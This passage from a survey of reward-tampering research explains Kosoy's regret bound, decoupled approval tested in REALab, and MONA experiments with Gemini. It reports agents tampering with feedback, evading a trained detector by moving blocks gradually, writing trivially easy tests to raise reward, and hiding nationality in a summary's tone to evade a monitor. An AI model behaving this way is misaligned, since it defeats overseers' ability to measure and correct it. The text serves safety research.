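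Kosoy therefore requires the reward to depend only on features of the situation that could make some observable difference. She proves that, for any continuous reward function of this kind that treats a mixture of situations as the average of its parts, some experiment gives an estimate that is correct on average. She also proves a regret bound for an agent that can see the state but does not know how the world works, and so does not know which states are valuable. As γ approaches 1, average regret per step is at most on the order of

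∛[ (τ + t) · (D₁ + 1) · (D₂ + 1) · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ)) ]

Here t is the longest expected duration of the experiment, τ measures how much a bad starting state can reduce long-run performance, and D₁ and D₂ measure the complexity of the possible reward functions. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the bound falls by a factor of about 3.7. With directly perceived rewards, the corresponding bound contains a square root and falls by a factor of about 7. The first bound falls less because the agent spends time on experiments.

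This bound is on regret, so it ensures good performance as well as describing the agent's aims. Whether it discourages tampering depends on the experiment. If the experiment is to read the dirt sensor, a reading from a taped sensor still counts as a success, but if it is to remove any tape, clean the lens and then take a reading, covering the sensor gains nothing. The designers therefore have to describe an experiment that the agent cannot corrupt. The bound also requires the agent to be able to recover from any mistake, so it does not cover tampering that permanently destroys the means of measurement.

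### Decoupled approval

The designs described so far require an agent with an explicit model of the world or of its own uncertainty. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead make a small change to standard training in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A supervisor scores individual actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and the agent learns to choose the action with the highest immediate score.

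This alone does not stop an action from corrupting its own score. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for sweeping and 0 for taping, but the tape adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor returns. The agent observes 1 when it sweeps and 10 when it tapes, so it learns to tape.

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and it learns only from the answer to that question. If it currently sweeps and tapes equally often, the tape adds an average of 5 to every answer. Questions about sweeping then get an average score of 6 and questions about taping get 5, so the agent learns to sweep. In general, if δ(k) is the supervisor's score for the action k in the question and c is the corruption, the average update for a policy gradient method is

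E[ (δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k) ] = E[ δ(k) · ∇ log π(k) ] + E[c] · E[ ∇ log π(k) ]

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities in π add up to 1, so the corruption cancels out. This works even if the supervisor does not recognise tampering.

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every answer. If the tape instead added 10 only to answers about taping, and the agent taped and swept equally often, answers about taping would average 5 and answers about sweeping would average 1, so the agent would learn to tape. But if it started by taping only 5% of the time, the averages would be 0.5 and 1, and it would learn to sweep. Uesato and colleagues expect some protection like this as long as tampering is rare, but they do not prove it. If corruption replaced every answer with the same number, the agent would learn nothing.

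### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulator that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent cannot alter. REALab stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which an agent can push or carry away. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later readings.

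The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 each and then open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever wrong by more than 10. One agent received its rewards through a secure channel, and the supervisor's scores came from a neural network trained that way.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
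|---|---|---|
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate, though most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from approval alone. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent with ordinary rewards heading straight for the blocks. An agent trained on approval alone gathered apples until its route brought it close to a block, then picked the block up. It had no reason to seek out chances to tamper, but it took one when it arose. Decoupling matters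 most when an agent would come across such chances while doing the task in the ordinary way.

The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues trained the agents with very accurate approval, which real supervisors may not be able to give. To judge an action that the agent did not take, a person has to imagine its consequences. They also needed about 100 million steps of simulated experience, far more than anyone could score by hand.

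### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to language models. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this judgement without seeing what actually happens next. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, maximised its reward over an episode, but a MONA agent does so over a single step.

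If an action prepares for later tampering, the later reward doesn't affect how training scores the action. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But it has an incentive to control the current approval, so it may try to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good.

One MONA experiment uses a grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans ahead pushes one box in front of the camera and then puts both boxes in the hole. This increases its total reward, since ten extra steps would lose it only 0.1 and the second box adds 1. The MONA agent does not block the camera, because the overseer gives no approval for moving towards it.

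In another experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. It got a higher observed reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

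In the remaining experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It called a Welsh applicant's debts very low compared with her income, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that she had very little money to spare. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

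The overseer's independence from outcomes was essential. The hidden signals returned when approval depended on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the signals and bet accordingly without telling anyone.

MONA does not help with tampering that takes a single step, such as a model giving its own answer a perfect grade. In the programming task, the model could also write a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps short enough for the overseer to evaluate properly.

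Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, if approval equals the long-run return of following an expert from the next state onwards, the MONA agent's return is at least as high as the expert's. The guarantee applies to the reward the agent trains on, which may be a flawed proxy. MONA also limits an agent to strategies whose value the overseer can see in advance. The program AlphaGo once beat a Go champion with the help of a move that experts at first took for a blunder, and a MONA agent would probably never have learned that move. Because of this limitation, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for more capable ones.

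### If the trained model has other goals

Everitt and colleagues (2021) analyze only the objective that designers give an agent. That is enough for a planner that calculates its actions from a written reward function, but a neural network trained on the same objective may learn to pursue something else. If it has come to value rocks for their own sake, it may avoid the user even though its designers intended it to be TI-ignoring. If it has come to value the feedback itself, it has a reason to forge that feedback, even if the direct-learning diagram implies otherwise. Kosoy's regret bound would not apply to the network either, because it concerns one particular algorithm.

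Value reinforcement learning could retain some protection, because its constraint is a test that actions must pass whatever the agent wants. But this works only if the designers can calculate B and C separately, without relying on a model that might give false values for them.

Decoupled approval and MONA act directly on the training process. The result for decoupled approval describes the average update, not just the final optimum, so it also applies to a partly trained network. If Turner is right that agents come to value what training has reinforced, then not reinforcing tampering is a real safeguard. But a language model may already know about tampering from its training text. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" of its own could pursue plans that MONA never rewarded. It could also take the first step of such a plan because that step happened to earn high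 approval.

Training against an imperfect detector can teach a model to evade it, as happened in the experiments with movable blocks. Uesato and colleagues point out that designers could instead use the detector to decide whether to deploy the finished model. This precaution does not depend on the model's goals.
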